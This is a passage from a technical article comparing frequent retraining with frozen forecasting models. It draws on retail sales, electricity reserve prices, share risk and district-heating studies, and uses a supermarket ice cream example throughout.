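The result hardly changes if the model multiplies the mean by a coefficient fitted by least squares to the latest 731 days. The coefficient is 1 before the rise, and the frozen copy keeps that value. The retrained copy's coefficient increases to about 1.003 in the first week because its training data now include seven days on which sales exceeded the recent mean. This reduces its forecast error that week by less than one portion a day. On day 8, it predicts almost 301 portions, while the frozen copy's forecast is exactly right.

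A frozen model follows the new level completely only if it gives recent sales enough weight. Suppose the forecast is $a + b\bar{y}_7$, where $\bar{y}_7$ is the seven-day mean. With $a = 80$ and $b = 0.6$, the forecast is correct at 200 portions, but after sales rise to 300 it settles at 260, which is 40 too low. In general, a fraction $1-b$ of the shift remains as an error until someone retrains the model.

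The training data determine $b$. If the level never changed during training, the recent mean does not help predict the next day, so least squares puts $b$ near zero and $a$ near 200. The model's forecasts then barely change in response to the campsite, even though it has the right input. Lags therefore help a frozen model adapt most when the training period contained changes in level.

### Differencing and scaling

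Analysts can also build the adjustment into the model so that it does not depend on an estimated coefficient. With differencing, the model predicts how much sales will change from yesterday, and the software adds that change to yesterday's sales. In the campsite example, only the first day's forecast would be wrong.

Repeating yesterday's value adapts faster than the seven-day mean, but it is less accurate when sales are noisy around a stable level, because yesterday's noise goes straight into the forecast. Its expected squared error is then $2s^2$, compared with $s^2(1 + 1/7)$ for the seven-day mean. For the supermarket, where $s$ is 20 portions, the RMSE is 28.3 when repeating yesterday's value and 21.4 when using the mean.

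With scaling, the software divides the recent values by their mean, the model predicts the next value as a ratio to that mean, and the software multiplies the ratio by the mean to get the forecast. If Saturday sales are usually 1.3 times the weekly mean, the model keeps 1.3 as a fixed parameter, and the forecast rises from 260 to 390 when the mean rises from 200 to 300.

A model that adds a fixed 60 portions on Saturdays would predict only 360 after the rise. But if the extra sales came from a hotel's standing order for 100 portions a day, 360 would be correct and the scaled forecast would be 30 too high. Each transformation suits a particular kind of change, and a frozen model adapts less well to other kinds.

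Large neural forecasters use scaling too. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe a network that first converts each past value $y$ to

$$z = \sinh^{-1}\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the history supplied for that forecast. The inverse hyperbolic sine acts like a logarithm on large values and reduces the influence of outliers. After the network has produced its forecast $\hat{z}$, the software returns it to the original units as $\mu + \sigma\sinh(\hat{z})$.

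When the history is long, scaling alone adjusts slowly to a sudden shift. Seven days at 300 portions raise the mean $\mu$ of a 731-day history by only one portion, so the network must infer the new level from the order of the values.

### State updates in exponential smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing stores one number, the level $\ell_t$, and updates it after every observation:

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha(y_t - \ell_{t-1}).$$

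The level is the forecast for the next day. It is a state, like that of a recurrent network, so it keeps changing in a frozen model even though the smoothing constant $\alpha$, a parameter, stays fixed.

With $\alpha = 0.25$, the level closes a quarter of the remaining gap each day. The errors on the first four days after the campsite opens are 100, 75, 56.3 and 42.2 portions, and they fall below one portion on day 18. They never reach zero, but they add up to $100/\alpha = 400$ portions, the same total as for the seven-day mean.

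More elaborate versions also update a trend and a seasonal pattern, each with its own fixed constant. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, used this property in a comparison on 30 datasets. They fitted exponential smoothing and ARIMA, a family of models built on lags and differences, to at most 200 observations from the first 60% of each series. They then applied the fitted models, without re-estimating the parameters, to a newer history of up to 2,000 observations ending just before each test window. The models could therefore start from the current level even though their parameters came from much older data.

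### Changes that recent inputs cannot correct

Lags and states mainly correct the level and do much less when the effect of another input changes. Suppose the frozen model starts from the mean sales of the last seven days and adds 8 portions for each degree that tomorrow is forecast to be warmer than the mean of those days. Then a new indoor pool opens, and customers buy only 5 extra portions per degree. In settled weather, the forecasts remain accurate because tomorrow's temperature is close to the recent mean. When the temperature jumps by 10 degrees, the forecast is 30 portions too high. The error returns with each change in the weather, and only a new estimate of the temperature effect removes it.

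The same is true of prices. Once the rival shop has weakened the effect of price cuts, as in the earlier example, the model forecasts about 30 portions too many whenever a price cut begins. Nixtla lists import tariffs, new competitors and the COVID-19 pandemic as events that can change how customers respond to discounts, and recommends full retraining in such cases.

A rolling average can also miss a change in the seasonal pattern. Suppose 60 portions of Saturday's sales move to Sunday. The weekly mean stays the same, so a model with fixed weekday effects forecasts 60 portions too many every Saturday and 60 too few every Sunday. A model that repeats the value from the same weekday last week is right again after one week. Exponential smoothing with a seasonal state also adapts, but more slowly, because it updates each weekday's effect only once a week.

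Tree models have a further problem with values outside their training range. A regression tree can't predict more than the highest sales in its training data, because each leaf predicts the average sales of a group of training days. If the highest was 320 portions and Saturday sales rise to 390, the forecast is at least 70 too low, however recent the inputs. Boosted trees add up the values of many leaves, and their forecast stops responding to an input once it has passed the last split on that input. Retraining helps once the training set includes enough high-selling days. Differencing or scaling sales often avoids the problem, because changes and ratios may stay within their old range even when sales don't.

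### Forecasting from a rolling context

A time-series foundation model is a network trained on a large collection of series so that others can use it on new series without further training. It forecasts in context, which means that the user supplies recent history and the network forecasts from it with fixed weights. The context is a rolling window even though the model is frozen, because each day the user adds the newest observation and, if the length is fixed, drops the oldest.

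TabPFN-TS shows most clearly how this resembles training. *From Tables to Time* (Hoo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method turns each past or future time step into a row of a table. Each row contains a running index, calendar features, automatically detected seasonal cycles and any other inputs whose future values are known, such as holidays, but no lagged values. Past rows also contain the observed value. Future rows leave it blank, and the network fills in all the blanks in one pass. The network, TabPFN-v2, learned to complete tables of this kind from millions of synthetic examples.

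TabPFN-TS takes the past rows as input instead of training on them as an ordinary regression would, so a changed response to temperature can affect the forecast without any change to the weights. If the context covers 12 weeks, it mixes old and new rows for the first 12 weeks after the indoor pool opens, as a rolling training window does after a break. After that, every row reflects the new temperature effect.

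TabPFN-TS, like tree models, is limited by the range of values in the data it is given. When Hoo and colleagues supplied 800 points of a rising series and asked for the next 200, the forecasts did not continue the trend beyond the values already observed. A rolling context eases this limit for short horizons, because each new high in the series extends the range.

Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 past time steps and groups them into patches of 16. It then alternates between two kinds of attention, a mechanism that lets a network combine information from different parts of its input. One combines patches along each series, and the other combines related series, such as sales, prices and temperature, at the same point in time. In one example from Ansari and colleagues, a shop closes for a long period. The sales data alone don't show why sales are zero, and the model's forecast becomes very uncertain.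 When another input marks the days on which the shop is open, the model forecasts the closure with little uncertainty and also predicts the reopening.

A test on river flow at 1,582 sites in Germany measures how much Chronos-2 can infer from its context. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median score was 0.15 when the model had only past flow and 0.68 when it also had weather data. The weights were the same both times, so the model must have inferred the link between weather and flow from the data supplied.

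Choosing the context length involves the same trade-off as choosing a training window. On one dataset in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the error of Google's TimesFM fell from 36% with 180 past observations to 21% with 1,260, then rose to 22.5% with 2,460. In *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026), Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues chose 12 weeks of hourly data for a growing heating network in Munich, where retraining did help conventional models. They found no further improvement with a full year of context. They leave open how quickly such models can distinguish relevant observations from outdated ones after a change.

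Frozen foundation models can beat models that are retrained often. Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with conventional models retrained for every test window on 100 forecasting tasks. On point forecasts, Chronos-2's average improvement over a seasonal naive forecast was 11.8 percentage points larger than that of the best conventional model. The models differ in much more than retraining, so the result does not show that retraining was useless for the conventional ones.

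### Fine-tuning and online correction

Fine-tuning retrains a foundation model on the user's own data, starting from its existing weights. The evidence on whether it helps is mixed. In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) found that it consistently improved accuracy across varied datasets. Jerome and Simon found that it rarely helped and raised the error by up to 52% on short series. They used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

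The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. In the river study, fine-tuning on data from the German sites raised Chronos-2's median score from 0.68 to about 0.90, matching a specialised ensemble. Some series in the LoRA comparison had fewer than 100 observations, which makes overfitting likely. Jerome and Simon also fine-tuned on only the first 60% of each series, while the unmodified models received newer history as context. Their result therefore provides little evidence about repeated fine-tuning on the latest data.

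Other studies found that fine-tuning had mixed effects. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) reports that it generally improved forecasts of business processes but sometimes made them worse. In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), fine-tuning substantially improved a smaller version of TimesFM, whose initial results were very poor, but worsened a larger version's results at all four context lengths.

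A cheaper option is to leave the foundation model frozen and correct its forecasts. Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, pair it with a small linear forecaster that they refit every 200 time steps. The final forecast is a weighted average of the two:

$$\hat{y} = w\,\hat{y}_{\text{foundation}} + (1-w)\,\hat{y}_{\text{linear}}.$$

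The weight $w$ rises when the foundation model has made the smaller errors. The method computes one version of the weight from all past errors and another from only recent ones, then combines the two according to how well each has worked.

The correction lowered the error in every reported case, by about 0.1% to 52%, across five foundation models, nine datasets and three horizons. An update on two processors took 0.38 seconds longer than running the foundation model alone. For one of the models, the correction was about 2,500 times faster than online fine-tuning and, on the datasets used to compare them, 5.9% more accurate on average.

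These gains are not necessarily a response to drift. The linear forecaster also learns lasting features of the series that the foundation model missed, and its weight tended to grow as it received more data. Both could happen in a stable system. Spoek and colleagues describe a related method, ORCA, which adds a linear correction to the frozen model's forecast. It reduced the average squared error on all eight datasets tested.

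Lee and colleagues tested models older than Chronos-2 and gave each only the last 520 observations, while the linear forecaster could learn from all the observations so far. The benefit may be smaller for a model that has thousands of past observations in its context.

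## Studies in which frequent retraining added little

Retraining improves forecasts little when the system is stable or when recent inputs already reflect most of a change. Researchers have found that frequent and infrequent retraining performed equally or almost equally well in forecasting shop sales, electricity reserves, the risk of share-price losses and the US economy. Much of this evidence comes from expanding windows and from retraining intervals of a week or more, so it applies only partly to a supermarket that retrains every night on a rolling window.

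### Point forecasts of retail sales

Zanotti compared ten retraining intervals on two retail datasets. One contains daily sales at Walmart between 2011 and 2016, with a separate series for each of 28,298 combinations of product and store. The other contains weekly sales of 15,053 products by 46 mostly online retailers between 2020 and 2024. All the models were global, meaning that each was trained on all the series in a dataset and used the same parameters for all of them.

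The ten models were a linear regression, a random forest, three versions of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and five neural networks. The random forest and one of the networks, an LSTM, ran only on the weekly data because of the computing they required. Over a one-year test, the models forecast the next 28 days from each day of the Walmart data and the next 13 weeks from each week of the weekly data. The retraining interval ranged from 7 to 364 days for Walmart and from 1 to 52 weeks for the weekly data. At the longest interval, the models went the whole test without retraining. Each retraining used all the data to date and kept the hyperparameters fixed.

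The Walmart results below show the point error (RMSSE) and the scaled multi-quantile loss. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Point error, retrained weekly | Point error, never retrained | Quantile loss, weekly | Quantile loss, every 30 days | Quantile loss, never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.274 |
| XGBoost | 0.738 | 0.736 | 0.245 | 0.247 | 0.254 |
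| LightGBM | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.252 |
| CatBoost | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.282 | 0.276 | 0.272 |
| MLP (a simple network) | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.263 | 0.266 | 0.277 |
| TCN (a convolutional network) | 0.849 | 0.845 | 0.272 | 0.275 | 0.284 |
| N-BEATSx | 0.798 | 0.797 | 0.262 | 0.269 | 0.276 |
| NHITS | 0.811 | 0.807 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.279 |

Seven of the eight models had the same or a slightly lower point error when Zanotti trained them only once. CatBoost's error was 1.1% higher without retraining, 2.3% higher with retraining every 90 days, and 0.5% higher with retraining every 60 days. If model age were the cause, the error should rise more steadily as retraining becomes less frequent, so the differences probably come from variation between training runs. CatBoost was also the least accurate of the eight models. Summarizing both datasets, Zanotti reports that point error rose by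 less than 5% without retraining.

Zanotti compared the retraining intervals with the Friedman-Nemenyi test, which ranks them from best to worst and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. For point forecasts on the Walmart data, the average ranks did not differ significantly at the 5% level, although weekly retraining ranked better on average.

The size of the dataset made a tie likely. Each Walmart series had at least 730 days of training data, so the first training set already contained more than 20 million observations. By the arithmetic for stable systems, the noise in the parameters was already close to zero, and another year of data could hardly reduce it. Retraining could have lowered the error only by picking up a change common to many products. If customers in one store stopped responding to discounts on one brand, the effect on parameters shared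 by 28,298 series would be tiny. A model trained on a single series has more to gain from retraining, because it has less data and can follow changes in that series.

Zanotti attributes the result to stable demand. The paper describes both datasets as free of significant trends and concept drift, but lists this as an assumption among its limitations and includes no separate test for drift. The evidence for stability is therefore mostly that accuracy was similar with and without frequent retraining. The models also received lags and rolling averages, which let them follow changes in the level of sales without retraining. Before averaging the scores, Zanotti dropped the series with the most extreme ones, about 0.5% of the total. This is standard practice, but products whose sales change suddenly are more likely than most to be dropped this way.

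The most frequent schedule tested on the Walmart data was weekly, because companies rarely retrain a global model every day. The lack of a daily schedule is a fairly small limitation for these data. A model retrained weekly is at most six days old when it makes a forecast, and six days are unlikely to matter if a year of ageing makes no measurable difference. The expanding window is a larger limitation, because the results can't show whether dropping the oldest sales would have helped or whether a short rolling window would have done harm.

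### Weekly sales, where retraining raised the error

On the weekly data, several models became more accurate as Zanotti retrained them less often:

| Model | Every week | Every 4 weeks | Every 8 weeks | Every 10 weeks | Every 13 weeks | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.898 | 1.865 | 1.851 | 1.809 | 1.833 | 1.797 |
| MLP | 1.554 | 1.472 | 1.475 | 1.480 | 1.480 | 1.455 |
| N-BEATSx | 1.704 | 1.561 | 1.525 | 1.544 | 1.462 | 1.456 |
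| NHITS | 1.705 | 1.556 | 1.460 | 1.528 | 1.453 | 1.451 |

The errors of N-BEATSx and NHITS were about 15% lower without retraining, and the advantage of less frequent retraining was statistically significant in the Friedman-Nemenyi test.

Stable demand can't explain why accuracy improved with less frequent retraining. In a stable system, a model retrained on an expanding window should be slightly better than a frozen one because it has more data, so something must have made the later models worse. The NHITS scores also vary irregularly, from 1.460 at 8 weeks to 1.528 at 10 weeks and 1.453 at 13, which would make sense if some training runs produced poor networks and certain schedules happened to avoid them. XGBoost improved by 5% as well, so the newer data may have contributed. Zanotti's results don't establish the cause, and until it is known, it would be rash to conclude that retraining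 less often improves accuracy in general.

Some of the other weekly results are weak evidence about retraining because the models fitted so badly. Linear regression had an RMSSE of about 7.5, five times that of the best networks, and CatBoost's was between 5 and 6.4. The LSTM and the TCN both scored exactly 1.960 at all ten intervals. Two different networks are unlikely to match that closely unless both were producing nearly the same trivial forecast, and retraining a model that has learned almost nothing makes no difference.

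Zanotti also looked for the best retraining interval for each individual series. For point forecasts, it was typically three to four weeks for the Walmart data and eight to ten weeks for the weekly data. These figures deserve little weight, because when ten intervals perform almost equally, which one comes out best for a given series is mostly luck and may change from one year to the next.

### Forecasts of quantiles

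Unlike the point forecasts for Walmart, the quantile forecasts benefited from retraining. Without it, the quantile loss rose by between 2% and 5% for seven of the eight models, while CatBoost's again fell. Monthly retraining avoided most of this increase, keeping the quantile loss for six of those seven models within about 1% of its level under weekly retraining. Differences between the most and least frequent schedules were statistically significant, but those between weekly and monthly retraining were not.

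The way Zanotti produced the quantile forecasts likely explains why they got worse without retraining while the point forecasts stayed the same. The models forecast only a single value, and a method called conformal inference added the quantiles. It uses the spread of the model's errors on a recent stretch of data to set the distance between the point forecast and each quantile. For Walmart, that stretch was 112 days long. Retraining updated both the model and this record of errors, so a frozen model kept an old record as well as old parameters.

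The weekly results support this reading. The LSTM's quantile loss rose steadily from 0.892 with weekly retraining to 1.003 with none, an increase of 12%. Its point error was the same at every interval, so the outdated spread must account for most of the rise. An analyst could in principle recompute the spread every night from the latest errors without retraining the model. Zanotti did not try this, so it is unclear how much of the gain from retraining would remain.

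Among the other weekly quantile forecasts, the random forest's loss rose by 9% without retraining, more than the 5% to 6% that Zanotti gives as typical. N-BEATSx did best when retrained every 13 weeks and NHITS when retrained every 8 weeks, and both did better with no retraining than with weekly retraining.

### Forecasts that keep changing

Besides its cost, frequent retraining can change the forecast for a given day without good reason. Suppose the supermarket orders ice cream for Saturday based on Monday's forecast of 300 portions. On Tuesday the retrained model forecasts 270 for the same Saturday, and on Wednesday it forecasts 310. If nothing has happened to justify the revisions, the buyers have changed their orders needlessly and may stop trusting the forecasts.

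Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured such revisions by comparing forecasts for the same date made at consecutive origins. The study used the same two retail datasets and added 2,557 daily series from the M4 competition, a forecasting contest with data from finance, industry, demographics and other fields. For some models, retraining caused most of the revisions. When CatBoost was never retrained, its average revision fell by about 80% on the Walmart data and about 70% on the weekly data. The average revision hardly changed for linear regression and LightGBM, which makes sense for methods that produce nearly the same model when trained on nearly the same data.

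Small revisions are a good sign only if the forecast still responds to real changes in the data, since a constant forecast would also be perfectly stable. Without retraining, the TCN's average revision on the Walmart data fell from 0.497 to 0.003, so its forecasts barely responded to the latest sales. Its point error did not increase, but it was less accurate than all the other models except CatBoost at every retraining interval.

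The odd result from the weekly sales also appeared in the M4 series, where all four networks tested had point errors 8% to 24% lower without retraining than with weekly retraining. Linear regression's score at every retraining interval was within half a percent of its score with weekly retraining. The scores of XGBoost and LightGBM also changed little between intervals, but their RMSSE values were above 15 throughout, so this is little evidence about the effect of retraining.

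### Exponential smoothing and partial updates

The same study seems to contain evidence for frequent retraining. Zanotti also fitted exponential smoothing and ARIMA models to each series separately. On the M4 data, the error of exponential smoothing rose from 1.606 with weekly retraining to 5.449 with none, and ARIMA did about as badly. Zanotti concludes that models fitted to single series depend more on retraining than global models do.

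The revisions suggest a different explanation. Without retraining, the average revision for both methods was 0.000 on every dataset where they ran, so the forecast for a given date did not change when new observations arrived. This means that the models' states, such as the current level of the series, had stopped updating along with the parameters. By the end of the test, the models were in effect forecasting most of a year ahead. For a series that behaves like a random walk, this alone would raise the error severalfold, even with perfect parameters. The global models in Zanotti's comparison did keep receiving new data. The results for exponential smoothing therefore show the harm from withholding new data and do not isolate the effect of re-estimating parameters.

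Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, studied exponential smoothing more closely, using two large sets of monthly and daily series. They varied what they updated as well as how often. Their options ranged from updating nothing to choosing the model's form again and re-estimating all its parameters at every review. Partial updates re-estimate only some of the parameters and may keep the existing form.

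The partial updates were about as accurate as the full ones, and sometimes more accurate, while requiring much less computing. Spiliotis and Petropoulos reached similar conclusions for popular machine-learning methods. They also note that unnecessary updates make forecasts less stable.

Choosing the form again could make forecasts worse. Suppose the supermarket's ice cream sales are growing so slowly that the data barely favour a model with a trend. A few unusually cold days could make the selection procedure drop the trend, and a few hot ones could bring it back. Each switch would change the forecasts for the coming months, even though sales growth had not changed. Keeping the form fixed and re-estimating only the smoothing constants avoids this. The result supports moderate updating, but it doesn't justify never updating.

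### Prices on the German reserve market

Electricity markets are a harder test than shop sales, which may well be stable over a year. German grid operators pay power plants and factories to stand ready to raise or lower their output or consumption, and choose the suppliers in daily auctions. Successful bidders receive the price they asked for, and those that asked too much receive nothing. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-as-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (Bezold, Baur and Sauer, 2025) forecasts the price for each four-hour block of the following day in four of these markets.

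One study trained ten types of model, including support vector regression, boosted trees and regularised linear models, on data from 2021 to 2023, and tested them on the first half of 2024. The inputs were the previous week's prices. One version of each model was not retrained during the six months, and others were retrained weekly or monthly on all the data to date. The study measured the revenue a supplier would have earned by bidding the forecast price.

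In all four markets, retraining slightly raised revenue for some models and slightly lowered it for others. Bezold and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of new data, since only a seventh of the training set was new even at the end of the test. In a stable system, that much new data would reduce the noise part of the excess error by no more than a seventh.

Prices changed a lot between the training and test periods. The median price of one of the four products rose from €1.33 to €3.62, and that of another fell from €2.99 to €1.34. A model that used only the time of day would have been badly wrong. These models took the latest week of prices as input, so they could follow the new level without retraining, like the supermarket's model after the campsite opened. The near-tie is therefore compatible with a large change in the market.

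It also does not show whether a rolling window would have done better. With an expanding window, at least six-sevenths of the training data came from before 2024, so the retrained models could not differ much from the frozen ones. Bezold and colleagues suggest trying a shorter training set, such as the last six months. They did not test daily retraining, because they assumed the market does not change significantly from one day to the next and estimated that daily retraining would need about 30 times the computing resources of monthly retraining.

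Revenue is a rough measure of forecast quality. In three of the markets, models with smaller errors earned more, but in the fourth, error and revenue were not correlated, so better forecasts there could have gone unnoticed. Subtracting a fixed amount from the forecast before bidding was much simpler than retraining and had a far larger effect. A bid just above the accepted price earns nothing, so it pays to bid a little below the forecast. The subtraction, with the amount chosen on the training data, raised the median model's revenue by 71% in one market and by 16% and 26% in two others, but did not help in the fourth.

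### The risk of losses on shares

Unlike the retail and electricity studies, *GARCH models for daily stock returns* (Ardia and Hoogerheide, 2014) compared daily with weekly retraining, for models that forecast how much share prices will fluctuate. Ardia and Hoogerheide used daily returns from 2000 to 2012 for the companies in the S&P 500 index, and re-estimated the parameters daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly.

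In its simplest form, a GARCH model forecasts the variance of tomorrow's return as

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = \omega + \alpha r_t^2 + \beta \sigma_t^2,$$

where $r_t$ is today's return, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance that the model had forecast for today, and $\omega$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are parameters. The variance is a state and changes every day. Take $\omega = 0.02$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.88$, with returns in percent. In calm times, the forecast standard deviation is 1%. After a fall of 5% in one day, the forecast variance becomes $0.02 + 2.5 + 0.88 = 3.4$, and the standard deviation rises to 1.8%. The model has reacted strongly to the fall without any change in its parameters.

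Ardia and Hoogerheide used such models to forecast two measures of risk. Value-at-Risk is the loss that a share should exceed on only 5% (or 1%) of days, and expected shortfall is the average loss on those days. For each share, they tested whether losses exceeded the Value-at-Risk forecast on the right proportion of days, whether those days clustered, and whether the average size of the excess losses was right. They then estimated the percentage of shares for which the model's forecasts were correct, allowing for some of the several hundred tests being wrong by chance.

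Daily and weekly re-estimation performed equally well, and monthly or even quarterly re-estimation was only marginally worse.

The period included the 2008 financial crisis, when share prices fluctuated far more than in the years before, so calm markets can't explain the small effect of re-estimation. The small effect fits the example above, in which most of the adaptation comes from changes in the state. The tests are not very sensitive, though. A correct 1% Value-at-Risk is exceeded on only two or three trading days a year, so a slightly better forecast may not change whether a share passes. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a large advantage of daily over weekly re-estimation than against a small one.

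### Unstable relations in the US economy

In all these cases, the parameters may not have changed much. But in the 1990s, economists' tests found that many parameters had changed, yet forecasters still gained little by adapting to the changes. Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, examined 76 monthly series on the US economy since the Second World War. They tested models that forecast each series from its own past, and models that added the past of one other series, which gives $76 \times 75 = 5{,}700$ pairs.

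The tests indicated widespread instability in both kinds of model. The version published in 1996 is worded a little more cautiously, describing substantial instability in a significant fraction of the models. Stock and Watson then compared the forecasts of sixteen models. Some were adaptive, including models whose parameters drift over time. The benchmarks were autoregressive models, either with fixed parameters or re-estimated recursively on an expanding window. The adaptive models had only limited success in improving on either benchmark.

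Rossi's (2021) review of forecasting in unstable conditions still cites Stock and Watson's work as evidence of instability in a wide variety of economic and financial series. But Boot and Pick explain that many breaks that a test can detect are too small to be worth adapting to. A time-varying model also has to estimate how its parameters change, and with a few hundred monthly observations the extra noise can easily cancel the benefit of adapting.

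### The cost of frequent retraining

If the errors are nearly equal, cost can decide how often to retrain. Zanotti recorded the computing time for the whole test year and converted it into money for a retailer about the size of Walmart, with 200,000 products in each of 5,000 stores, at $3.50 per hour of cloud computing. For daily data, the estimates were:

| Model | Retrained weekly | Every 30 days | Never |
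|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | $530,000 | $152,000 | $40,000 |
| LightGBM | $1,526,000 | $455,000 | $146,000 |
| MLP | $604,000 | $420,000 | $366,000 |
| NHITS | $755,000 | $470,000 | $385,000 |
| Average of all eight models | $755,000 | $380,000 | $270,000 |

Retraining XGBoost monthly instead of weekly saves more than 70%. The savings are smaller for the neural networks because, in this set-up, they take a long time to produce the daily forecasts even when they aren't retrained. On the weekly data, the average cost fell by 95%, from $259,000 to $13,000, although the very slow random forest accounts for much of the difference.

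XGBoost's recorded times fit a pattern of about 15 minutes for a year's forecasts plus about five minutes for each training run. At that rate, daily retraining would increase computing time over the test year from a little over 4 hours to about 28, and the retailer's bill from $530,000 to about $3.5 million. Judging by the point forecasts, the extra spending would bring almost no benefit.

Combining models multiplies the cost, because each one has to be retrained. In *The cost of ensembling*, Zanotti (2025) averaged the forecasts of two to five of the same models, choosing either the most accurate or the fastest. On the Walmart data, these ensembles cost about $2.25 million on average with weekly retraining and about $500,000 without retraining. Without retraining, the point errors of the accurate ensembles hardly changed, while those of the fast ensembles rose by less than 2% on the Walmart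 data and less than 3% on the weekly data.

An ensemble that is never retrained therefore takes less computation than the average single model with weekly retraining. Whether it is also more accurate depends on the data. When the ensemble and the single model were both retrained weekly, averaging the two most accurate models gave a 5% lower error than the best single model on the weekly data, but no improvement on the Walmart data. Zanotti chose the ensemble members after seeing their test scores, which makes the ensembles look slightly more accurate than they are.

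These sums are large only because the retailer forecasts a billion series. Retraining XGBoost weekly costs about a twentieth of a cent per series a year. A single supermarket with one ice cream model would have a tiny computing bill even if it retrained every night. Its analysts are likely to care more about the time spent checking each new model and the orders changed because of needless revisions.

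## Studies in which retraining lowered the error

In most of those comparisons, the frozen models were at most a year old when the test ended. Spoek and colleagues left theirs unchanged for four years in a heating network that kept growing. By the fourth year, retraining lowered the average error by 18%.

### A growing heating network in Munich

Spoek and colleagues forecast the heat load of a district-heating network in Munich, which pipes hot water from a central plant to buildings including hotels and offices. The network's annual heat supply rose substantially as it expanded, and it supplied eleven buildings by the end of the study. The researchers trained four neural networks, three versions of boosted trees and an ensemble on data from 2020. Every day, each of these eight setups forecast the heat load for the next 24 hours.

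One copy of each setup stayed frozen until the end of 2024. Spoek and colleagues retrained the other from scratch on the preceding twelve months whenever KSWIN, a drift detector, signalled a change in the heat load. This happened 149 times in four years, or about once every ten days. The errors below are RMSEs as a percentage of the mean heat load, averaged over the eight setups:

| Year | Frozen | Retrained | Reduction | Alarms |
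|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19.96 | 19.09 | 4.4% | 65 |
| 2022 | 19.55 | 17.62 | 9.9% | 26 |
| 2023 | 22.85 | 19.67 | 13.9% | 27 |
| 2024 | 20.69 | 16.89 | 18.4% | 31 |

The difference was statistically significant in every year.

The year 2024 was easier to forecast than 2021. The retrained models' error fell by 12% between those years, and the errors of Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, which forecast from the latest twelve weeks with fixed weights, fell by about 14%. The frozen models' error was less than one percentage point higher in 2024 than in 2021, so an operator who watched only those models would hardly have noticed them ageing.

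The foundation models therefore serve as a reference point. In 2021, the frozen setups' average error was 4.7 percentage points above that of TabPFN-TS and 5.4 above that of Chronos-2. By 2024, these gaps had grown to 7.6 and 8.2 points. With retraining, they stayed between 3.3 and 3.9 points for TabPFN-TS and between 3.7 and 4.5 for Chronos-2, with no steady trend, so the gaps widened because the frozen setups aged. The gap that remained with retraining might be due to better models or to the shorter window of data. Spoek and colleagues did not separate these explanations.

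Retraining helped least in 2021, the year the detector raised the most alarms. The detector monitored the heat load itself, which changes with the weather as well as with new buildings. The study also had no copy of the model retrained on a fixed schedule, so it can't show whether the alarms came at useful times to retrain.

### Differences between the models

The averages hide large differences between the setups. Over all four years, the errors were:

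| Setup | Frozen | Retrained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, direct | 30.03 | 19.31 | −36% |
| LightGBM, direct | 26.21 | 18.81 | −28% |
| DeepAR (a recurrent network) | 20.34 | 16.38 | −19% |
| LightGBM, recursive | 21.62 | 20.75 | −4% |
| Ensemble | 16.64 | 16.26 | −2% |
| TFT (a network with attention) | 16.94 | 16.57 | −2% |
| Feed-forward network | 19.23 | 19.97 | +4% |
| DLinear (a linear network) | 18.99 | 19.79 | +4% |

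The top three setups account for almost the whole average gain, because the changes in the other five nearly cancel out.

Tree models can't predict beyond their training range, and the load kept growing. This probably explains much of the gain for XGBoost and direct LightGBM, although Spoek and colleagues did not test it. It can't fully explain the results, because recursive LightGBM also consists of trees and gained only 4%. A recursive model forecasts one hour ahead and uses each forecast as an input for the next, whereas a direct model forecasts every hour of the day from data available at the start. The recursive version may therefore have relied more on the latest load and less on relations learned in 2020.

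The two networks that got worse made little use of the temperature forecast and relied mainly on the load history, so new data may have done little to improve them. Chance may also have contributed. Each frozen network came from a single training run with one random seed and was used for four years, and a difference of 4% is not much larger than the spread between seeds in some of the studies described earlier.

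### Model age or a better training year

The frozen models were getting old, but they had also been trained on data from 2020. That may have been a poor year for training because it was the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and the network supplies hotels, restaurants and offices. The distribution of the heat load also changed much more between 2020 and 2021 than between later years. Spoek and colleagues measured the change with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It was 0.39 between 2020 and 2021, and 0.16 to 0.18 for each later pair of years.

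The disadvantage of the frozen models nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024, which suggests that the network kept changing. If an unusual training year were the whole explanation, the disadvantage should have levelled off around the end of 2021, once the retrained copies had replaced all their 2020 data. The increase is not proof, because the later training years may also have been more typical than 2021.

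Spoek and colleagues also trained the same eight setups once on data from 2023 and used them throughout 2024. The average error of these models was 17.5%, compared with 20.7% for the copies trained on 2020 data and 16.9% for those retrained after alarms. Training once on newer data therefore provided 3.2 of the 3.8 percentage points gained in 2024, so an operator who retrained every January would have got most of the benefit.

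Even retraining the whole suite all 149 times took only about seven and a half hours of computing, an average of three minutes each time.

Separating the effect of a model's age from the quality of its training year would require comparing models of the same age trained on different years. This would take additional frozen copies trained on 2021 and 2022.

### Artificial growth of a known size

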